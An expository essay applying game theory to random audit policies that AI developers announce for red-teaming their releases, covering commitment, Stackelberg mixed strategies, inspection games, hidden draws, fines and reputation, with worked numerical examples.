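# The credibility of announced random audit policies between AI developers and auditors

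## What a developer announces when it announces random audits

A random audit policy fixes how often checks happen and leaves to chance which items get checked. An AI developer can adopt such a policy for its own products and make it public. Suppose a developer announces that it will pick 60% of its releases at random and red-team each of those thoroughly before shipping it. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails, and a thorough test of this kind, by or for the developer, is a *probe*. An outside auditor with limited staff reads the announcement and must decide how deeply to inspect the next release, without knowing whether the developer probed it.

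How much weight the auditor should give the announcement depends on three questions, which are easy to run together.

A *commitment* is an arrangement, such as a contract with a heavy enough penalty, that binds the developer to its announced policy by making departure impossible or unprofitable. A policy is *credible* if the developer would still find it worth carrying out when the time comes. A penalty can make a policy credible, but a policy that serves the developer's own interest at every step is credible without one.

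A policy is *verifiable* if an outsider could establish a breach from the evidence they have. The risk is an *undetectable deviation*, a departure from the policy that changes nothing the other side observes. For example, a developer could repeat its random selection in private until it draws a convenient release, then show only the last result.

Announcing random audits does not always change the auditor's *best response*, which is the choice that serves the auditor best given what it expects the developer to do. A promise can be binding and open for anyone to check, but set so low a rate (1% of releases, say) that the best response doesn't change. Or a developer may hold itself strictly to 60% through an internal rule that no outsider can see, which gives the auditor no grounds for relying on it.

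### The policy and the draw

A developer that says it will probe each release with 60 per cent probability is announcing a *sampling policy*. The *draw* is the result of the random selection, for instance that release 14 gets a probe and release 15 does not. Someone who sees only the draws can't be sure what the policy is, because a developer that honestly selects each release independently with 60 per cent probability will still probe four or fewer out of ten about one time in six.

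The figure also doesn't specify how the developer selects releases to probe. It might draw independently for each release, or it might promise exactly six probes in every ten releases. A quota keeps the workload steady, but it lets people work out how many probes remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who must spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer run of periods while the inspected party counts them. Once the inspections run out, that party can safely break the rules in every remaining period. Similarly, if a developer's six probes happen to fall early, whoever builds the remaining releases knows that nobody will test them. Independent draws avoid this problem because each release has the same chance of being probed, whatever happened before.

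A developer can publish a policy of random audits while keeping the randomly drawn dates secret. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, distinguish how an auditor sets its schedule from how much of that schedule the audited firm knows. A public policy with secret dates therefore differs from a random schedule that the auditor publishes in advance. In their simulations, a firm that knew the dates could escape detection by complying only on those dates.

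How long the draw must stay secret depends on who might exploit it. The people who build a release should not learn the result until they can no longer change the release, because a team that knows early that it won't be audited can cut corners. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) builds this secrecy into its proposal, in which researchers must explain AI-written work to an independent examiner. The auditors prepare without telling the people responsible for the work. They give notice only when they schedule the meeting, which follows too soon for anyone to acquire understanding they lacked. If the meeting does not take place by the deadline, the work goes on hold. After preparing, auditors may decide that an item does not need a full audit, unless a sampling requirement selected it. That exception matters for any random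 policy, because if auditors could excuse the items they drew, the share of items fully audited could fall well below the stated rate.

By contrast, if the auditor in the opening case learns the draw before deciding how deeply to look, it will respond to the fact that release 15 went unprobed, and the 60% will no longer affect its decision. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that committing to a probability differs from choosing at random which action to commit to, because in the second case the other player sees the outcome before acting.

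### Why anyone leaves the choice to chance

The plainest reason to audit only a sample is that auditors lack the resources to inspect everything. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) starts from the premise that limits on personnel, equipment and time usually rule out complete surveillance, and deep inspection of AI developers is especially resource-intensive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026 the evaluation organisation METR placed one staff member at Anthropic for three weeks to red-team part of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI on a single incident, which was so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Auditors cannot yet do work of this depth on every release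 from every developer.

Under some conditions, random sampling gives much of the benefit of full coverage. If a share *f* of items would fail an audit and failures are independent, *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. In Bodkin and colleagues' table, a 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits at a failure rate of 25%, 44 at 10%, and 90 at 5%. A modest sample will therefore expose a widespread fault quickly but is much less likely to catch a rare one, so for low failure rates Bodkin and colleagues rely on warning signs to direct the auditors' attention. The developer in the opening case faces the same limit, since under a 60% policy any particular dangerous release has a 40% chance of shipping without a probe.

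Auditing every second release would also keep costs down, but people can prepare for a fixed schedule. Charnock and colleagues worry that a developer that knows the review date could curate its documents or influence how its staff behave. Burnat and Davidson give an elementary proof that if the audit dates are fixed and known, and leave out even one reporting round, a firm can misreport in that round, report honestly in all the others, and never show the auditor a discrepancy.

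The usual remedy is the unannounced visit. The developer agrees to a period in which a review could come but doesn't know the date. Charnock and colleagues call this standard practice in international nuclear safeguards and in the oversight of food and drug manufacturing. They also note that the developer must arrange vetting, supervised devices and staff for the outsiders at short notice, and might have to pause a large training run. Surprise may add little when the target is hard to doctor in advance. A developer that samples its own releases presumably avoids most of the burden of hosting outsiders, but the outsiders then don't control which releases are selected.

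### The example in numbers

The following example is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers measure nothing real. For each release, the developer either probes or skips the probe. The auditor chooses between a *light review*, which relies mostly on the developer's record, and a *full audit*, which inspects in depth. Actual proposals contain a similar choice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four levels of assurance: at the lower ones auditors lean heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they can rule out materially significant deception. (The upper two levels are not yet feasible, by their own account.)

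Each cell gives the developer's loss and then the auditor's, so smaller is better.

| | Light review | Full audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe** | 2 / 0 | 7 / 3 |
| **Skip** | 0 / 6 | 5 / 3 |

One can read the numbers as amounts of money. A probe costs the developer 2. A full audit costs the developer 5, in staff time and delay, and costs the auditor 3. A light review of a release that nobody probed costs the auditor 6, which represents the flaws the review is likely to miss.

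If the auditor does a light review, the developer loses 0 by skipping probing and 2 by probing. If the auditor does a full audit, the developer loses 5 by skipping and 7 by probing. The developer loses 2 less by skipping in either case, so it skips. The auditor can predict this. With an unprobed release, the auditor loses 6 if it does a light review and 3 if it does a full audit, so it does a full audit. The developer therefore loses 5 and the auditor loses 3.

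This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that each side's choice is a best response to the other's. It is also the only one. The developer loses less by skipping than by probing, whether the auditor does a light review or a full audit, so it would never choose to probe, even some of the time. If the developer skips, the auditor's best response is a full audit.

Yet both parties do worse at 5 / 3 than they would at 2 / 0, with a probe and a light review, and the developer can't bring them closer to 2 / 0 just by declaring its 60%. An auditor who believed the declaration would expect to lose 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 with a light review, less than the 3 it would lose with a full audit, and would choose the light review. But a developer facing a light review reduces its loss by 2 if it skips the probe, so it has a reason to skip the probe on every release, including those the draw selected. The auditor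 foresees this and audits in full. The losses are 5 / 3 again, and would be the same if the developer had declared 90% or 100%.

Conitzer makes this argument about a small game in which the first player ranks the four outcomes as the developer does here, and the second player's best responses follow the same pattern as the auditor's. If the first player only says that she will take the less tempting action, she always gains by backing out. Her opponent expects this and plays as if she had said nothing.

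The reasoning rests on assumptions that a real developer might dispute. The example treats each release in isolation, with no reputation at stake and no way for the auditor to find out afterwards whether the probe took place. It also assumes that the developer gains nothing from finding flaws. A developer that expected to save more than 2 by catching its own mistakes would probe everything without promising anything, and an auditor who knew that could relax. The example therefore describes a case where the developer bears the cost of testing and others suffer most of the harm.

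### Who moves first

Game theorists call randomising with fixed probabilities, as in the 60% policy, a *mixed strategy*. A *leader* commits to a strategy first, and a *follower* observes the commitment and then chooses. A *Stackelberg mixed strategy*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the best mixed strategy for a leader that can bind itself before the follower moves. What a developer could gain from such a strategy is the reason to take its announcements seriously. Conitzer stresses that the definition requires the leader to be unable to backtrack and the follower to see what the leader committed to.

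Either player in a two-player game can be modeled as the leader and given the advantage of that role, and most of the literature chooses the inspector. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992), Avenhaus and Okada described an "inspector-leadership principle", under which the inspector tells the other side its procedures. The survey *Inspection games* by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treats an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it as a natural fit for the subject. Most recent work on AI also makes the auditor the leader. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), the auditor commits to how it will follow up on different measures of harm. The developer sees this and shifts its safety effort so that the remaining harm is where the auditor sees least. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) has one auditing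 leader and many followers. An exception is *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits that check whether a company has removed people's data from a trained system. Neither side leads in this model, because the company and the auditor choose without seeing each other's choice, as happens with unannounced audits.

Von Stengel gives a reason for the habit. The inspected party must obey the rules, so it cannot openly declare that it will sometimes break them, whereas an inspector can openly use a "roulette wheel" with a verifiable probability to decide whether to inspect. A developer that announces a 60% policy does openly declare that 40% of its releases will ship without a probe. It can do so only because, in the case supposed here, no rule requires a probe of every release. If a law or contract did require one, the announcement would be an admission of non-compliance.

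In the usual inspection game, the inspector wants to inspect only if the other side is cheating, and the other side wants to cheat only if no inspection is coming. Both therefore have reason to be unpredictable, the equilibrium is typically mixed, and the inspector randomises even without a commitment. The developer in the example, however, prefers to skip, whatever the auditor does. It would not randomise at all without a commitment, so its 60% depends entirely on whatever makes the promise binding.

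## Game theory: what a binding random policy gains

Suppose the promise is binding. The developer announces a probing rate and carries out every probe the random draw selects, and the auditor knows it will. The auditor sees the rate but not the draw, then chooses between a light review and a full audit. These assumptions are generous, since a developer will often want to skip a probe it has drawn and an auditor can rarely observe the rate directly. The result is therefore an upper bound on what an announcement could achieve.

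### The example solved

Each release gets a probe with announced probability *p*. With the losses given earlier, the auditor loses 6(1 − *p*) on average from a light review and always loses 3 from a full audit. The light review is the better choice when 6(1 − *p*) < 3, that is, when *p* > 1/2.

The developer's expected loss is 5 + 2*p* below the threshold, where a full audit follows every time, and 2*p* above it.

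| Announced rate | Auditor's loss, light review | Auditor's loss, full audit | Auditor's choice | Developer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | Full audit | 5 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 3 | Full audit | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | Either | 1 or 6 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 | Light review | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Light review | 2 |

A rate below 1/2 is worse for the developer than no policy. At 40%, for example, it pays for the probes and still gets the full audit. Above 1/2, extra probes cost money without changing what the auditor does. The developer therefore does best with a rate as close to 1/2 as it safely can choose, where it loses about 1. It would lose 2 by probing every release and 5 without any commitment.

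The developer takes the whole gain from this policy. At 1/2, the auditor's expected loss is still 3, as it was before the developer promised anything, and half the releases ship with neither a probe nor a full audit. If the developer could only promise to probe everything or nothing, it would promise to probe everything, and the auditor would lose 0. The option of randomising therefore leaves the developer 1 better off and the auditor 3 worse off.

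The threshold depends only on the auditor's costs. If a full audit costs the auditor *F*, and a light review of an unprobed release costs it *M*, the auditor chooses the light review once *p* exceeds 1 − *F*/*M*. Raising *M* from 6 to 60 raises the threshold to 95%, where the developer saves only 0.1 per release by sampling instead of probing everything. For flaws that could do great harm, the threshold is therefore close to complete coverage, provided that the auditor's losses reflect the harm. If *F* is larger than *M*, the auditor would choose the light review even without an announcement.

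The developer also needs a reason to avoid full audits. In this example, each one lowers its payoff by 5. If each lowered it by less than 1, the developer would rather accept full audits than probe half its releases.

### Keeping the draw from the auditor

All this holds only while the draw stays hidden from the auditor. Conitzer distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from randomising over which action to commit to, and the running example shows how much this distinction matters.

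Suppose the developer tosses a fair coin to decide whether to probe each release and publishes the result before the auditor starts. The auditor then does a light review of each probed release and a full audit of each unprobed one. The developer loses 2 on each probed release and 5 on each unprobed one, an average of 3.5, compared with about 1 when the draw stays hidden. If the developer probes with probability *p*, the average loss is 5 − 3*p*, which never falls below 2, so publishing the draws does no better than promising to probe every release.

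Conitzer's own small game has the same pattern, with payoffs to the leader in place of losses. The leader gets 1 without commitment and 2 by committing to the less tempting action. She gets 2.49 by committing to play that action with probability 0.51 and the tempting one with probability 0.49, and she can come as close to 2.5 as she likes. If she randomises first and then commits openly to the outcome, she can't get more than 2.

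The auditor would do better if it could see the draw. At a probe rate of 1/2, it would lose 0 on the releases with a probe and 3 on the others, for an average loss of 1.5 instead of the current 3. The auditor therefore has good reason to ask which releases the developer probed before deciding how deeply to look, and the developer has good reason to refuse. Hiding the draw from the people who build the release is a separate matter, and it benefits both the auditor and the developer.

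Conitzer reports a proof, from his joint work with Dmytro Korzhyk, that a leader facing a single follower gains nothing by hinting at the outcome of its random draw. A developer would give such hints if it recommended a light review for some releases and a full audit for others, and let the recommendations depend partly on the draw. With one follower, there is always an optimal policy under which the leader makes the same recommendation every time, which amounts to a plain mixed strategy. With three or more players, such as a developer and two auditors, the best policy may need hints.

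### Computing the best commitment

When each side has only two actions, one can find the best rate just by looking at the payoffs. But a real developer might choose among dozens of test programmes, and the auditor might have several possible responses. The standard method for such cases is *linear programming*, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. Conitzer traces this use of it to his 2006 work with Tuomas Sandholm and to a 2010 paper by von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir.

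For each of the follower's possible responses, the method finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make that response the follower's best. Each response has its own optimization program, and the running example has two.

- **Light review.** Minimise 2*p*, subject to 6(1 − *p*) ≤ 3. The solution is *p* = 1/2, with a loss of 1.
- **Full audit.** Minimise 5 + 2*p*, subject to 3 ≤ 6(1 − *p*). The solution is *p* = 0, with a loss of 5.

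The developer compares the two results and takes the smaller loss. In general notation, let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the payoffs of leader and follower, and let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the leader puts on action *a*. For each follower response *b*\*, the program is:

maximise Σ *u*₁(*a*, *b*\*) *p*(*a*)

subject to Σ [*u*₂(*a*, *b*\*) − *u*₂(*a*, *b*)] *p*(*a*) ≥ 0 for every alternative response *b*,

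with all the probabilities non-negative and adding up to 1. The constraint keeps the follower content with *b*\*. Some programs may have no solution, because no policy makes that response a best one, but at least one always does.

The computation needed to find an optimal commitment grows only moderately with the size of the game. Checking every mixture on a grid would be far slower. With probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 92,378 mixtures for 10 test programmes and about 20 million for 20. Conitzer also points out that nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, so an optimal commitment is in this sense easier to compute.

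However, the constraint contains the follower's payoffs, so a developer can't compute its best rate without knowing how much the auditor loses by doing a full audit or by missing a flaw.

### When commitment helps the leader

Von Stengel and Zamir proved that the power to commit to a mixed strategy never hurts the leader. In Conitzer's sketch of the argument, the leader takes any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment and commits to the strategy she plays there. The follower's equilibrium actions are still best responses, so she does at least as well as before if he breaks ties in her favour. If he might break ties differently, her payoff could fall anywhere in a range, but that range is at least as favourable to her as the range of Nash equilibrium payoffs.

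The result applies to the best available commitment, and a bad one can hurt. The developer that binds itself to 40% loses 5.8 instead of the 5 it could have lost. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player would be foolish to announce rock but loses nothing by announcing an equal chance of all three moves.

The result also does not protect the follower. In the running example, the auditor never has to lose more than 3, because it can always choose a full audit. An auditor that lost more from a full audit when the developer probed less would not have this limit.

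In a *zero-sum* game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, committing openly to her best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts a player. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that she can guarantee herself the same payoff whether she reveals her strategy first or her opponent reveals his.

So any gain to a developer from a binding announcement must come from interests it shares with the auditor. In the running example, the developer loses 5 and the auditor loses 3 from a full audit, and the policy's benefit comes from avoiding that audit. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a textbook chapter on verification, similarly questions whether inspections are zero-sum, since both sides want to avoid false alarms and, in practice, inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases. But if a developer only wanted to get flaws past the auditor, and the auditor only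 wanted to catch them, the developer would gain nothing by announcing a rate.

### The cliff at one half

The developer's best loss of 1 assumes that the auditor picks the light review at exactly 1/2. The auditor loses 3 with either choice at that point, so it could equally pick the full audit. The developer would then lose 7 on half its releases and 5 on the other half, an average of 6, which is worse than if it had made no promise.

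Game theorists often assume that a follower settles ties in the leader's favour, and they call the result a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) calls such an equilibrium *unstable* if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The policy of probing exactly half the releases is unstable in this sense.

Their main theorem shows that this applies beyond the example. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader's optimal commitment is unique and is either a *pure* strategy (a single action taken for certain) or an unstable mixed strategy. If both players' payoffs are random, then with probability 1 the optimal commitment is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

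The table above shows the geometry behind the theorem. As long as the follower's response stays the same, the leader's payoff changes in a straight line as she shifts probability from one action to another, so she does best by going as far as she can in one direction, until she reaches a pure strategy or the follower is about to switch. A best strategy that is truly mixed therefore lies on the border between two responses, where the follower is indifferent. The leader is safe there only if she is also indifferent between the two responses, which has probability zero with random payoffs.

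The damage from an unlucky tie can be large. In the running example, the gap is 5, the developer's whole cost of a full audit. Bulinski and colleagues also bound the chance of a small gap. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly from the range −*W* to *W*, the probability that the optimum is mixed and has a gap of at most Δ is at most proportional to Δ/*W* when *W* is large. Real payoffs are not random draws, and some games are exceptions to the theorem because of their structure. In zero-sum games, for example, every strong Stackelberg equilibrium is stable. But there is no obvious reason to expect such an exception when the interests of a developer and an auditor partly overlap.

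The leader can avoid relying on a tie by adjusting her strategy slightly. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that in almost all games this gets her as close as she likes to her best payoff, even when the follower settles every tie against her. At a rate of 0.6, the developer loses 1.2, only 0.2 more than the ideal. The auditor loses 2.4 with a light review and 3 with a full audit, so it now strictly prefers the light review.

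The margin should be larger when the developer knows the auditor less well. Bulinski and colleagues warn that a leader who stays too near the threshold can be hurt by a follower who makes small mistakes or accepts a small loss. At a rate of 0.51, the light review costs the auditor only 0.06 less than the full audit, so a small misjudgement could change its choice. At 0.6, the difference is 0.6. Even that may not be enough if the developer has misread the auditor's concern about missed flaws. If a light review of an unprobed release costs the auditor 8 instead of 6, the light review costs 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 on average, so the auditor chooses the full audit and the developer loses 6.2. At a rate of 0.65, the auditor would choose the light review in both cases, and the developer would lose only 1.3.

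This uncertainty helps the auditor, which loses less because a developer that has to guess the threshold will probe more than the minimum. A developer that knew the threshold exactly would leave the auditor almost none of the gain. The auditor therefore has some reason not to disclose exactly what would satisfy it, but if it is too vague, the developer may set too low a rate and waste its probes.

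### Steering where the auditor looks

So far the auditor has only chosen how deeply to inspect, but it may also have to choose where. Suppose a system could cause a loss of 10 through misuse for hacking and a loss of 4 through leaks of private data (again, invented numbers). For each release the developer can probe only one of these two areas, so its probing rates for them sum to 1. The auditor can also inspect only one, and it chooses the area where it expects the larger loss from unprobed flaws.

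If the developer probes hacking with probability *q* and privacy with probability 1 − *q*, the unprobed loss is 10(1 − *q*) for hacking and 4*q* for privacy. These losses are equal when *q* = 10/14, or about 0.71. The auditor inspects hacking when *q* is below that value and privacy when it is above.

A developer could use this to keep outsiders away from its work on hacking, perhaps because it fears for its trade secrets or expects an inspection there to delay its most valuable product. Binding itself to a rate of 0.72 lowers the unprobed loss for hacking to 2.8 and raises the loss for privacy to 2.88. The auditor then correctly chooses to inspect privacy, because the unprobed loss there is slightly higher.

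The harm comes from the choice of rates. If the developer always probed privacy, the auditor would examine hacking, and together they would cover both areas on every release. They would also cover both if the developer always probed hacking and the auditor examined privacy. When the developer probes hacking at a rate of 0.72, nobody examines hacking in 28% of releases. The lowest rate that moves the auditor is close to the rate that leaves the most unexamined.

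The developer can steer the auditor more easily if it also supplies the estimates of possible harm. With losses of *a* and *b* in the two areas, the auditor leaves the area with loss *a* once the probing rate there exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the developer estimated the loss from hacking at 7 in its risk assessment and the auditor accepted that figure, a rate of 0.64 would be enough to make the auditor switch to the other area.

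An auditor could guard against this by announcing in advance that it will inspect some minimum share of releases for hacking, whatever the developer's rates are. This would make it partly a leader instead of a pure follower.

### When the inspector leads

The idea of an inspector who leads goes back to a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler, whose analysis von Stengel extends and simplifies. According to the survey by Avenhaus and colleagues, the wider study of inspection games began with arms control in the 1960s.

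Von Stengel analyses a single round of the usual inspection game, in which the inspected party wants to violate only if it will not be inspected. At some inspection rate *p*\*, obeying and violating are equally attractive to that party.

Without commitment, the inspector inspects at the rate *p*\*, and the inspected party violates some of the time. If the inspector can commit, its best policy is to announce the same rate, and the inspected party then always obeys. The inspector is better off, and the inspected party's payoff is unchanged.

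Von Stengel's formulas for several rounds cover a simple case with two periods, one inspection and one intended violation. An undetected violation gives the inspected party a payoff of 1 and the inspector −1, while a detected one gives them −1 and −1/2. With or without commitment, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise saves the inspection for the second. Without commitment, the inspected party violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. With commitment, the inspected party complies in the first period and violates in the second only if the inspector has already used the inspection. This reduces the inspector's expected loss to 1/3, while the inspected party's expected gain is 1/3 in both cases.

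As in the running example, the leader gets the whole gain, and the inspected party is indifferent at *p*\*. Maschler assumed that an indifferent party would act in the inspector's interest, but he noted that an inspector could get almost the same result by committing to slightly more than *p*\*.

Von Stengel's inspector announces the rate it would have used anyway, whereas a leading developer that would never probe unless bound has to promise something quite unlike its normal conduct. Conitzer reports a result comparable to von Stengel's for *security games*, in which a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker picks one. Under a mild assumption, every optimal commitment for the defender is also a strategy it could play in a Nash equilibrium without commitment. An inspector facing a fully obedient party would still be tempted to break its promise to save the cost of inspecting,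 but keeping that promise requires a smaller change from its usual behaviour than the developer has to make.

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adapts security games to auditing. Its main example is a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The hospital can audit one of several targets, and it commits to a probability of auditing each one and to a level of punishment. Punishment also harms the hospital, because a climate of fear lowers productivity. The employee sees the policy and picks the violation that benefits them most. As in the method above, the paper solves one optimisation problem for each target the employee might choose. Here the constraints are not linear, because the punishment level multiplies the audit probabilities, so the paper develops an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the optimum.

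If the hospital's best policy includes some punishment and there is more than one target to watch, every target it audits at all is equally tempting to the employee. This resembles the point at 0.71 in the two-area example, where neither area is a better place to look.

Blocki and colleagues give two reasons for publishing the audit method, and both also apply to developers. Employees may learn the method by observation anyway, and security engineers have long held that a mechanism should stay safe when everyone knows how it works. The hospital is also closer to an AI developer than an arms inspector is, since it audits work done within its own organization. A developer's own staff will also see the probing rate it announces. The developer inspects the teams that build its releases, and can hope to deter carelessness, while the outside auditor inspects the developer. A single published rate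 has to serve both purposes, even though the rate that best deters the teams may not satisfy the auditor.

### Hostile followers and disclosed audits

A recent paper, *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, drops the assumption that followers break ties in the leader's favor. In its model, a principal, such as a benefits agency, commits to audit rates for different claims, and the claimants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. One example has two kinds of claimant in equal numbers, entitled to 1 and to 2. The penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4, and each audit costs 1. Everyone claims 2 if the agency audits less than a quarter of the claims for 2, and everyone tells the truth if it audits more than a quarter.

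At a rate of exactly one quarter, the claimants are indifferent, and the worst equilibrium gives the agency a payoff of 0.25. Just above one quarter, the agency gets close to 1.875. No rate is optimal, because an agency above one quarter can always do slightly better by moving closer to it. The paper therefore provides an algorithm that gets within any chosen distance of the best achievable result. A developer facing a hostile auditor is in the same situation, since a rate of 0.51 is better than 0.6, and 0.501 is better still, but 0.5 is much worse than any of these.

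The paper also addresses whether a leader should announce fixed audit rates or a rule for adjusting them. An adaptive agency looks at the overall pattern of claims before setting its rates, so it can threaten to audit everybody if the pattern looks suspicious. This flexibility gains the agency nothing over the best fixed rates, provided that penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments. The result gives some support to simple policies, but it assumes a very large population of claimants in which no single one affects the pattern, and that assumption fails for a lone AI developer or auditor.

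*Governing AI Forgetting* compares disclosed and undisclosed audits of data removal. The auditor chooses how many tests to run, each of which may miss incomplete removal. The company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, knowing that thorough removal makes its model perform worse and that failing an audit brings a fine. In the undisclosed version, neither side moves first, while in the disclosed version, the auditor announces the number of tests and the company then responds.

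The auditor's overall payoff is always higher when it discloses the number of tests. That payoff has two parts: the fines it collects minus the cost of testing, and the thoroughness of removal. An undisclosed number can't influence the company, so the auditor chooses it based only on fines and costs. When the auditor announces the number, it can also consider how the company will react.

Disclosure can also reduce compliance. If the auditor gives enough weight to money relative to thoroughness, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company is less thorough in removing the data people asked it to delete. The auditor's payoff still rises because it spends less on testing and collects more in fines. The paper's proofs assume that the auditor knows how much performance the company loses through deletion, and its simulations are calibrated on a small classifier of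 handwritten digits, so they provide little evidence of how big these effects would be for large AI systems.

More generally, making a policy binding and public secures a better outcome for whoever writes it. An auditor in this model announces the policy that serves its own mix of aims, just as the developer in the running example announces a rate near 1/2 when everyone else would prefer 1. Whether the public also gains depends on how closely the writer's losses track the harm to other people, or on whether an outside rule sets a minimum rate.

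## Game theory: why the announcer is tempted not to follow through

All the developer's gains in the last section depended on it carrying out every probe the draw selected. But once the auditor has settled on a light review, the developer saves 2 by skipping a selected probe and loses nothing that day.

An auditor who expects this won't relax, which is why the example ended at 5 / 3 when the developer could only make a promise. Economists call such a plan *time-inconsistent* because it is the best plan to announce but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

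### An inspector who deters everyone finds nothing

An inspector who announces an audit rate first is tempted not to follow through. If the announced rate makes everyone obey, as in von Stengel's game, the visits find nothing but still take staff time.

*Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) models this with a regulator that meets one firm after another. An inspection costs the regulator *i* and a conviction brings it *y*, so inspecting a firm that is sure to obey loses *i*. If the regulator meets a firm only once and cannot commit to inspecting, the firm offends with probability *i*/*y*, the rate at which the expected gain from an inspection equals its cost. For example, if an inspection costs 1 and the regulator values a conviction at 10, one firm in ten offends.

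A developer that probes its own teams is in a similar position to an inspector. If the threat of a probe makes the teams careful, the probes find no problems, and whoever pays for red-teaming has a reason to cut the budget. But an inspector is less tempted to skip inspections when compliance slips, because there is then something to find, while the developer in the running example is just as tempted to skip its checks as before.

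### Auditing without commitment

Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, credit Reinganum and Wilde (1985) with showing that an inspector in a one-off encounter can't achieve full compliance without full commitment. This leaves open how much non-compliance remains and how much auditing takes place.

Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studied a *principal*, who pays for work and may audit it, and an *agent*, who does the work and alone knows what it costs. An agent with low costs can claim high ones to get more money, and an audit would expose the lie. The principal can't commit to auditing, so the contract must give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. These aims conflict because an audit is worth its cost only if some agents are lying.

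In the standard theory of audit contracts, the principal balances efficient production against the extra profit that agents earn from their private knowledge. In Khalil's model, agents earn no such profit, and the principal balances efficiency against non-compliance instead. The principal asks a high-cost agent to produce more than it would ask for if it knew the agent's costs, and audits with a higher probability than a principal who can commit. The two results are linked because raising a high-cost agent's output increases what a low-cost agent gains by posing as one, and more auditing is needed to cancel that gain.

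An inspector who can't commit to an audit policy audits more and gets less compliance than one who can. But in the running example, a developer that isn't bound by its announcement doesn't probe at all.

An inspector can ease the problem by arranging to know less. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) adds a mediator to a setting like Khalil's. The agent reports its costs to the mediator, who draws a contract at random, with odds that depend on the report. The principal (the inspector) sees the contract but not the report.

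Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit costs 1 and a fine brings in 4. Auditing the agents on the high-cost contract then pays only if at least a quarter of them have low costs. If every agent reported honestly and received the matching contract, none of them would, so the audits would stop and low-cost agents would start lying. The mediator prevents this by putting some low-cost agents on the high-cost contract, which gives the principal a reason to keep auditing. Similarly, an auditor who had a developer's complete and honest list of its safe releases would have no reason to check any of them.

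A second remedy is to make audits cover their own cost even when everyone is honest. Baron and Besanko (1984) showed that a principal who can commit should set any penalty at either zero or the maximum, and can then save money by auditing less often. Pollrich (2015), in the preliminary paper *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment*, shows that this result fails without commitment. In his model, an agent who honestly reports high costs and is audited pays a fine equal to the cost of the audit, while a liar pays the maximum. The principal raises the honest agent's pay in advance to make up for the expected fine. Because the fine covers the cost of the audit even when the agent was honest, the principal is willing to carry it out.

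If a share φ of agents have low costs, an audit costs *c*, and the maximum fine is *P*, then auditing high-cost claims with a small probability α changes the principal's payoff by α(φ*P* − *c*) compared with a contract with no audits, which is a gain when *P* exceeds *c*/φ. If the only possible fines are zero and *P*, audits become worthwhile only at a higher value of *P*.

An inaccurate audit can have the same effect. If it always catches liars but also wrongly flags an honest high-cost agent with probability *c*/*P*, the expected fine from honest agents again equals the audit's cost. The principal gains because mistakes bring in money, which gives it a troubling incentive to prefer a less accurate audit. As an example of how explicit such incentives can become, Dilmé and Garrett mention the police department in Ferguson, Missouri, which focused on raising revenue by writing tickets.

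A developer could use the first version without fining anyone. If a customer or insurer paid the developer 2 for each completed probe, skipping one would save nothing.

### Fines for skipped probes

The most direct way to bind the developer is a contract that fines it an amount *F* for each drawn probe it skips. (*F* no longer stands for the auditor's cost of a full audit.) Suppose each skipped probe is discovered with probability *q*. The developer saves 2 by skipping and expects to pay *qF*, so it keeps its promise if *qF* is at least 2. A fine of 2 is enough if every skipped probe is discovered, but the fine must be at least 20 if only one in ten is.

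Those figures assume every probe costs the same. Suppose probing one release would delay a launch and cost the developer 20. If one breach in ten is detected, the fine would have to be at least 200. A fine set for ordinary weeks will therefore be too low when the developer is in a hurry, which may also be when the release most needs a probe.

A fine also requires someone to check for skipped probes. If the fine works, the developer never skips, the checks find nothing, and whoever pays for them is tempted to stop, like the inspector at the start of this section. The contract has moved the commitment problem from the developer to the enforcer. That may still be an improvement if the enforcer checks many developers or has a legal duty to check.

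### Reputation over many releases

A developer that expects to deal with the same auditor again has more to lose than a fine. Suppose the auditor does light reviews until it sees a breach, then audits every later release in full. After a detected breach, the developer would go back to skipping every probe and would lose 5 per release instead of 1.2, which is 3.8 more on each later release.

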